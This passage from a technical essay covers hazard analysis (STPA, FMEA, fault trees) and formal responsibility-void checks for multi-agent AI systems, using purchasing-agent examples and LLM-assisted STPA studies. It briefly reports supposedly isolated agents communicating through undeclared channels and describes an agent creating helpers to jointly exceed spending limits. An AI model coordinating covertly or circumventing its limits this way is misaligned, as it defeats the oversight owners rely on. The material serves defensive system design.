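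When agents can create other agents, the control diagram has no fixed list of controllers. Suppose the owners limit each purchasing agent to one order, and agent A creates a helper that can also buy. Together, A and its helper can overdraw the account without either exceeding its limit. A limit on total spending from the account would still hold however many helpers A created. *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems* (Eslami and Yu, 2026) describes five levels of agency. At the highest level, agents can redesign the control structure and its goals while the system runs.

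Engineers had to deal with systems that reorganise themselves before language-model agents became common. Diemert and Weber (2023), in *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis*, divide such changes into four types, which can be applied to new agents:

| Type of change | Example with purchasing agents | When to check it |
|---|---|---|
| It doesn't affect safety. | A creates a helper that compares prices and can't buy. | Confirm once that it really can't buy. |
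| It comes from a list of options that are safe in all conditions. | A creates a helper from an approved template, and the account has a fixed limit on its total. | Before the system runs |
| It comes from a list of options that are safe only in some conditions. | A creates a helper that may buy only while no other order is waiting. | Before the system runs, with the condition tested each time |
| Nobody can list the options or show them to be safe in advance. | A writes its helper's instructions and chooses its tools. | Each time, while the system is running |

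Owners who want to rely on checking for responsibility voids in advance should avoid the last type of helper, or at least keep such helpers away from anything that can cause a listed harm.

Shared memory is easy to leave out of the analysis because it looks like storage rather than a controller or a process. Suppose the purchasing agents share a note of the account's balance. A and B both read "$10,000" before either has recorded an order, so A can't tell whether B is about to spend the money. The note needs an owner, such as payment software that reserves the money when the first order arrives and refuses any order the remainder can't cover. Shared tools can also cause trouble. If the approver cancels orders through the same service that the agents use to place them, a rush of orders could delay a cancellation until it is too late.

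Sharing a model creates another kind of hidden link between agents. Reid and colleagues warn that agents built on similar models may fail on the same inputs. A void check would count an approver and its backup as two agents even if both ran on one model, but the same misleading invoice might cause both to fail.

When agents have different owners, nobody may have the authority to draw the whole diagram. Reid and colleagues limit their guidance to agents under one organisation for this reason. If agent C belonged to a supplier, the account's owners might not know C's instructions or be told when the supplier changed C's model. They could still run a void check by treating C as part of the surroundings and assuming that it might do anything its access allows. This is stricter than trusting the supplier's description, and the owners can use it to find which of C's permissions they need to limit.

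Agents can also communicate through undeclared channels. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that supposedly isolated agents at OpenAI did so. Secret coordination alone does not break a controller's guarantee, because a void check requires the guarantee to hold against every combination of the other agents' choices, including those they agree on in secret. The guarantee fails if the channel gives an agent a new action, such as using another agent's permissions. Secret contact is also a problem when the owners were relying on two agents to check each other independently.

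### A record for each harm

After diagramming its agents as well as it can, a team could keep a short record for each harm with six entries: the assigned controller, its control action, its feedback, its deadline, its backup and the result of the check. An STPA analyst would collect most of the first five, while the result comes from the game model.

Suppose the purchasing agents' orders take an hour to settle. During that hour, an approver program and a human supervisor can each cancel orders, but the bank won't let them cancel the last one left. The approver acts at once. The supervisor steps in only if the approver stops working or leaves too many orders in place, and needs 15 minutes to decide and have the bank cancel the orders. The account holds $10,000 and each order costs $6,000, as before.

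| | Overdraft | Nobody orders anything | The most urgent of the orders gets cancelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Assigned controller** | Approver | Nobody | Approver |
| **Control action** | Cancel all but one order | Place an order | Cancel the less urgent orders |
| **Feedback** | Orders and balance, from the bank | None, since agents can't see each other's orders | None about urgency |
| **Deadline** | 60 minutes after the orders | None set | 60 minutes after the orders |
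| **Backup** | Supervisor, who must see the problem within 45 minutes | None named | Supervisor, who can't see urgency either |
| **Verdict** | No void; the backup is deliberate | No void, but nobody has the job | Void |

The overdraft needs no repair. The bank protects the last order, so any purchasing agent could ensure a purchase by ordering, and the second column therefore has what Jiang and Naumov call diffusion of responsibility. The owners could repair this by giving agent A the job of ordering if no order has appeared by a certain time, and letting A see the list of orders.

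Closing the void in the last column requires better feedback. If the owners gave the approver a list of their priorities, the approver could immediately cancel every order except the most urgent, and nobody could then cancel the remaining one. The list should come from the owners, because each agent might describe its own order as urgent.

People should also use permissions, logs and tests to fill in the record, rather than asking the agents who is in charge. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026) found that what agents said about responsibility had little connection with how they behaved in joint decisions.

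### When to check again

To guard against controls that decay, Barrett and colleagues recommend a procedure for reviewing any change before it takes effect and a regular audit for problems that have developed unnoticed. Both are easier if the team keeps a record for each harm, because it can then see which entries a change affects and repeat only those parts of the check.

| Change | What to check again |
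|---|---|
| A new model or version | The feedback and deadlines of everyone who oversees it, as it may work faster or make different mistakes |
| A new tool, permission or credential | Every harm that the agent can now cause, prevent or stop others from preventing |
| A new agent, or a new ability to create agents | Whether each controller's guarantee still holds with another agent acting |
| A new prompt or role | Who has each duty, and who acts first |
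| A change to shared memory, a data feed or a screen | What each controller can tell apart, and how soon |
| A new owner or supplier | Who can still give commands and see reports |
| More work or fewer staff | Whether people can still meet their deadlines |

Gradual changes need a limit chosen in advance, because each day's change may seem too small to review. For the purchasing agents, the owners could measure how long warnings take to reach the supervisor. If the time rises from 20 minutes to 40, the backup still works, but it will fail past 45. An alarm at 35 minutes would give the owners time to fix the delay.

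Ordinary use can also make a record out of date. After one purchase, the account holds $4,000, so even a single order would overdraw it by $2,000. The bank still won't let anyone cancel the last order, and no purchasing agent can stop the others from ordering. Every overdraft is now a void, although the agents, models and permissions haven't changed. The owners should change the bank's rule so that it protects the last order only when the account can pay for it, and include the balance in the game model so that the check covers every possible balance.

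## Judging how much a passed check is worth

Suppose the owners of the shared account correct the bank's rule and repeat both checks. The game model no longer contains a void, and the STPA analyst has dealt with every loss scenario. The owners still need to know how likely it is that somebody missed something. The proof that the model has no void covers only the harms and agents in the model, which its author took from the hazard analysis. The proof's value therefore depends partly on how well people using STPA find hazards.

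### STPA against older methods

Researchers usually compare STPA with two older methods. In fault tree analysis, which Bell Laboratories developed in the early 1960s for the Minuteman missile, analysts start with an accident or hazard and work backwards through the combinations of events that could cause it. In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), they start with the components, ask how each could fail, and trace the effects on the whole system.

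In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) tested all three methods with 21 students in Stuttgart, only five of whom had a background in safety analysis. Three groups of seven wrote safety requirements for the software in a train door, a car's anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision avoidance system. Each group used each method once, on a different system each time, after two hours of training in that method.

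| Method | Share of requirements listed | Types of requirement covered | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 minutes |
| FMEA | 33% | 63% | 94 minutes |
| Fault trees | 23% | 40% | 88 minutes |

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner call the first measure "recall", which normally means the proportion of all the real items that a search finds. But the three averages add up to 100%, so they seem to show only each method's share of the requirements that the students listed. On that reading, groups using STPA listed about a third more requirements than groups using FMEA, and nearly twice as many as groups using fault trees. The figures don't show how many requirements no group found.

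STPA took the longest, although its users listed slightly more requirements per minute than FMEA users. They may have run short of time, since each session lasted only two hours. The differences in the number of requirements were statistically significant, but they come from just nine group reports, three for each method. The list of requirement types came partly from Leveson's own classification of control flaws, which may have favoured STPA.

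Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, got a more even result. They studied a car system that warns the driver of a collision ahead and brakes if the driver doesn't respond. One researcher had already found 22 hazards using STPA. Another, who hadn't seen those results, found 21 using FMEA. Eleven of the STPA hazards matched 13 of the FMEA ones, because two of the STPA descriptions were broader. That left 11 hazards that only the STPA analyst found and eight that only the FMEA analyst found, making 30 in all. (The paper's text gives the first of these numbers as nine, but its list of matches has 11.)

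The eight hazards missing from the STPA included failures to switch from automatic to manual braking and back. The FMEA analyst gave each of these a risk score of 80 out of 125, among the highest in the analysis. The omission is surprising because transfers of control are just what an STPA analyst should be looking for. However, the STPA analyst gave more detailed causes, especially for lost and delayed messages.

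Sulaman and colleagues conclude that FMEA and STPA produced similar results and complemented each other. Only one analyst applied each method, so some of the differences may have come from the analysts. The FMEA analyst had 20 years of experience in industry, while the STPA analyst had five years in research.

STPA's own developers have reported clearer results in its favour. In *Model-Based Analysis of Socio-Technical Risk*, Leveson (2004) applied it to the aircraft collision avoidance system TCAS and found the results "more comprehensive and complete" than an existing fault tree by the research organisation MITRE. She chose TCAS partly because that fault tree already existed, so the comparison was not blind. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner also describe a 2014 study of aircraft wheel brakes, in which Leveson and colleagues used STPA to identify hazards involving software, people and operations that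 a standard aviation process had left out.

Leveson also co-supervised Peper's 2017 thesis, *Systems Thinking Applied to Automation and Workplace Safety*, which compared STPA with an industry-standard risk assessment at an aerospace manufacturer. Two similar teams analysed the same semi-automated production process several months apart. A long-standing company expert led the standard assessment and a newly trained employee led the STPA, so experience should have favoured the older method. Peper concluded that STPA was better equipped for modern factories. But the criteria, which Peper developed with the company, included whether a method considered flawed software requirements, the role of management and the reasons behind human mistakes, all of which Leveson designed STPA to cover.

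The independent studies therefore support a more modest claim than the developers make. People using STPA seem to find at least as many problems as people using older methods, and some of the problems are different. Establishing whether they find the most important problems is harder, because researchers would have to follow the systems for years and see what went wrong.

### Google's trial on its own services

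Google has used STPA on a much larger scale. In *The Evolution of SRE at Google*, an article in USENIX's online magazine, Falzone and Treynor Sloss (2024) report that each analysis took "engineer-weeks". Engineers found hundreds of dangerous scenarios before any of these scenarios caused an outage. According to *STPA for Software Workshop* (Klein, Barroso and Holthaus, 2026), one of the presenters has spent five years applying STPA and a related accident investigation method to dozens of Google's internal systems.

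The article works through one incident in detail. A Google program monitors how much computing capacity each service uses and reduces the quota of any service that consistently uses less than its allowance. In 2021 the program received figures that understated a critical service's usage, so it scheduled a large cut. The system delayed the cut for several weeks to give someone time to intervene, but nobody received a notice, and the cut caused a significant outage.

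When engineers applied STPA to this program, they quickly identified wrong usage figures as a danger. Until then they had focused on making the program calculate the right quota from whatever figures it received. Falzone and Treynor Sloss add that Google's engineers have anticipated similar problems in many other systems.

This is encouraging, but it is based on one well-chosen incident rather than a systematic comparison with Google's past outages, and hindsight may have made the weak point easier to see. In a fairer test, engineers would analyze the designs of several systems as they stood before known outages, without knowing what had happened. Researchers could then count how many of the outages the engineers predicted and how many of their warnings were not followed by an outage.

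An analysis can also be much quicker. In the Google podcast episode *The One with STPA, Jeffrey Snover, and Theo Klein*, the engineer Theo Klein describes spending 90 minutes with the developers of a program that would add road closures to Google Maps. They had not yet built it, and everyone who had looked at the design had approved it, but the group found about three gaps.

One gap was in how the program would detect new closures. It would compare each new list of closures with the previous one and add any new closures to the map. If an addition failed, the closure would be in both lists at the next comparison, so the program would find no change and never retry it. Google Maps could then send drivers across a parade route. The program needed to compare each new list with the map instead.

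### Why two analysts may disagree

Sulaman and colleagues cite safety specialist Felix Redmill's warning that two risk analysts who start with the same information will very probably reach different results. The warning applies to hazard analysis in general, but it is a problem for anyone who wants to treat an STPA as a test that a design can pass.

Thomas's structured method for writing loss scenarios is a partial answer. The analyst starts with four broad classes of scenario, in which the problem lies in the controller's decision, its feedback, the path of its command or the process itself, and adds detail later. The classes cover every case at this level, so a reviewer can easily see whether the analyst has skipped one. Thomas reports that the method makes results more consistent and less dependent on who does the analysis. It also gives analysts a clear stopping point. However, it has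 more rules and takes longer to learn.

Analysts still have to explain why each broad scenario might happen, and Thomas says they may need to ask experts on the system. Two analysts who consult different experts could fill in the same four classes with different causes. His claim about consistency is an observation from trials of the method. To measure consistency, researchers could have several teams analyse the same system separately and compare their findings.

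Replacing the human analyst with a language model doesn't remove the variation. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* describes a test in which an STPA tool analysed its own design. The researchers had drawn up eight rules for governing such tools. The tool arrived at all eight with a strong pair of models, but only three with a weaker pair.

Disagreement can also be hard to measure. An early version of the same tool compared items by their labels, so it reported complete disagreement between two models that had only used different names for the same controllers.

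### Estimating what everyone missed

The four ways a command can be unsafe, like Thomas's four classes, give an analyst a complete set of questions to ask about each command. An analyst who answers them all may still have missed a loss, controller, command or cause.

Even experts leave things out of their analyses. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to check which losses each hazard could lead to in examples from Leveson and Thomas's handbook. In a radiation therapy example, one hazard was that someone other than the patient might receive radiation unnecessarily. The handbook hadn't linked it to the loss that covered injuries to such people.

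No test can show that an analysis is complete, but two independent analyses can give a rough idea of how much is missing. Biologists use a similar method to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them, put them back, and check what proportion of a second catch is marked.

In the car study, the two analysts found 30 distinct hazards between them. The FMEA analyst found 19 of these, including 11 of the STPA analyst's 22, or half. If the FMEA analyst also found half of all the hazards that exist, the total would be about 38, leaving about eight that neither analyst found.

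The estimate assumes that the second analyst is as likely to find a hazard the first analyst found as any other hazard. Hazards that are obvious to everyone would make the estimate too low, while hazards that only one of the methods is suited to finding would make it too high. The estimate is still more informative than the number of hazards on a single list, and the owners of an important system could get it by paying for a second analysis.

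### Making the work faster

An STPA can produce a lot of paperwork. Raeisdanaei and colleagues point out that a system with 5 components and 20 commands could have 80 unsafe control actions, one of each of the four kinds for every command. With four kinds of loss scenario for each unsafe control action, there could be 320 scenarios to write and maintain.

They asked the language model GPT-4o to do some of this work for the airliner's wheel brakes, using the diagram from the handbook. People familiar with STPA then judged the results:

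| Output | Correct and useful | Correct but useless | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 unsafe control actions | 39 | 6 | 5 |
| 50 loss scenarios | 49 | 1 | 0 |

The second row looks too good. The model had also received hazards from the handbook's other examples, and 22 of its 50 scenarios were about those rather than the aircraft's brakes. One described a satellite that couldn't collect scientific data. The judges marked all 22 correct and useful, although the paper defines an incorrect scenario as one that doesn't pertain to the system. If those 22 were marked not useful, 27 of the 50 scenarios would count as useful, or 54%. That is close to two earlier studies the paper cites, where about half of a model's outputs or fewer were correct.

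GPT-4o is now well out of date, so current models would probably make fewer such mistakes. A more lasting problem is that counting wrong answers doesn't show how many right ones the model left out. Omissions are usually worse in a safety analysis, because an engineer can delete a useless scenario but has no reason to look for a missing one.

The tool in *Who Analyses the Analyser?* addresses some omissions by creating a blank entry for every combination of controller, command and way of being unsafe. The model has to fill each entry with an unsafe control action or explain why none applies. But the model also lists the controllers and commands. If it omits a controller, the tool creates no entries for it, and the finished form can still look complete. An engineer would also need to review the unsafe control actions, which numbered between 45 and 183 per system in tests with models from five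 companies.

### Choosing what to fix first

STPA has no step for ranking hazards by likelihood. In FMEA, analysts score each failure from 1 to 5 for severity, likelihood and detection, then multiply the scores. A team with hundreds of scenarios and a limited budget may reasonably want a similar score.

The usual reply is that nobody knows the likelihoods. Engineers can count how often a valve sticks, but they have no such record for a flaw in new software. In the car study, the FMEA analyst gave an attack that impersonates one of the car's sensors the highest score for severity and the lowest for likelihood, for an overall score of 15 out of 125. That score may be right, but it depends heavily on a guess about what attackers will do.

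Klein says his team at Google Maps considers how many ways a scenario could happen and, more importantly, how much it would cost to prevent. His colleague Jeffrey Snover acknowledges that this departs from the approach taught at MIT, where analysts expect designers to deal with every scenario. Dealing with every scenario is reasonable for a nuclear plant but impractical for most commercial software. Ranking scenarios by cost is a sensible way to find cheap improvements, but when two fixes cost about the same, someone still has to judge which danger is more likely or more serious.

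### The same objections to void checks

A proof covers every combination of choices in its model, which no hazard analyst can promise to do. Two people who correctly run a void check on the same model will also get the same answer, but they may disagree about how to write the model. In the example of the driver who braked at a yellow light, starting the model one minute earlier made the lorry driver responsible too.

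A void check misses any harm left off its list. If a logician had modelled only the hazards that the STPA found in the car study, the model would have left out eight of the 30, including both failures to switch between automatic and manual braking. The check could still have passed, with a valid proof that covered neither failure.

Leaving out an agent can be just as serious. Suppose a model passes the check because the purchasing agents' approver can refuse any order and so prevent every overdraft. The model's author didn't know that an office manager has a payment card for the same account. If the account holds $10,000, the approver accepts a $6,000 order, and the manager then spends $5,000 on the card, the account is overdrawn by $1,000 through a payment the approver had no power to refuse.

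A void check needs a description of the system precise enough for a computer to check, and large models can be slow to check. Klein contrasts STPA with TLA+, a language for writing such descriptions. He finds specifying behaviour exhaustively tedious, while STPA analysts can start from the general responsibilities of each part. A basic check also doesn't rank the voids it finds, so it treats a void that could arise every day the same as one that needs an extraordinary coincidence.

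Void checks also have much less practical evidence behind them. Their support comes mainly from theorems and small examples, such as the missile officers and the polluted lakes, which show that the definitions have precise consequences. Kurpiewski's timings of related software, on card games and simulated drones, show that computers can handle some fairly large models. None of this shows whether engineers can write accurate models of working systems, or whether the voids they find predict accidents well.

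Google's quota outage suggests that a field trial might find an engineer who could cancel any scheduled quota cut but couldn't tell which cuts were mistaken. That engineer would be in the same position as the supervisor without a screen. A void check would reveal the problem only if the analyst also counted wasted computing capacity as a harm. An STPA analyst could find the same weakness without adding that harm, by asking how the engineer would learn about a cut.

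### What each result entitles someone to conclude

STPA has no formal pass mark. The nearest equivalent is that the analysts have gone through every command and have no untreated scenarios left.

| | STPA | Void check |
|---|---|---|
| **Pass** | This team knows of no untreated way for the listed hazards to occur. Another team might find one. | Whenever a listed harm occurs in the model, at least one agent could have guaranteed its prevention. |
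| **Failure** | The team has described a way for a hazard to occur. Engineers can investigate whether it is possible in the real system. | The model contains a harm that no single agent could have ruled out. Either the real system does too, or the model is wrong. |

A failure is usually easier to act on than a pass. The developers of the road closure program could confirm the gap they had found by making one update fail and watching what happened. The owners of the purchasing agents could confirm a void by having two agents place orders in a test account and checking whether anyone had permission to stop both.

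If the owners find that someone did have that permission, they should correct the model. If nobody did, the void is real, but the owners may still accept it, as Montana did under its old clemency rules.

A design can pass a void check and still have an STPA scenario in which the approver misreads an invoice and accepts too many orders. The two results don't conflict, because the approver had the power to refuse the orders and failed to use it. The owners still need to fix the scenario.

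To judge how far to trust a pass, owners could give the STPA team a copy of the design with ten planted faults, such as a report that arrives too late or a duty with no command to carry it out. If the team finds only six, it has probably missed real faults too, although those may be harder or easier to spot than the planted ones.

To test the void check, the owners could change the model so that the approver can't refuse orders, then run the proof again. If the check still passes, another agent may be able to prevent the overdraft. If the owners know of no such agent, either the model includes a power that an agent doesn't have, or its author forgot to list the overdraft as a harm.
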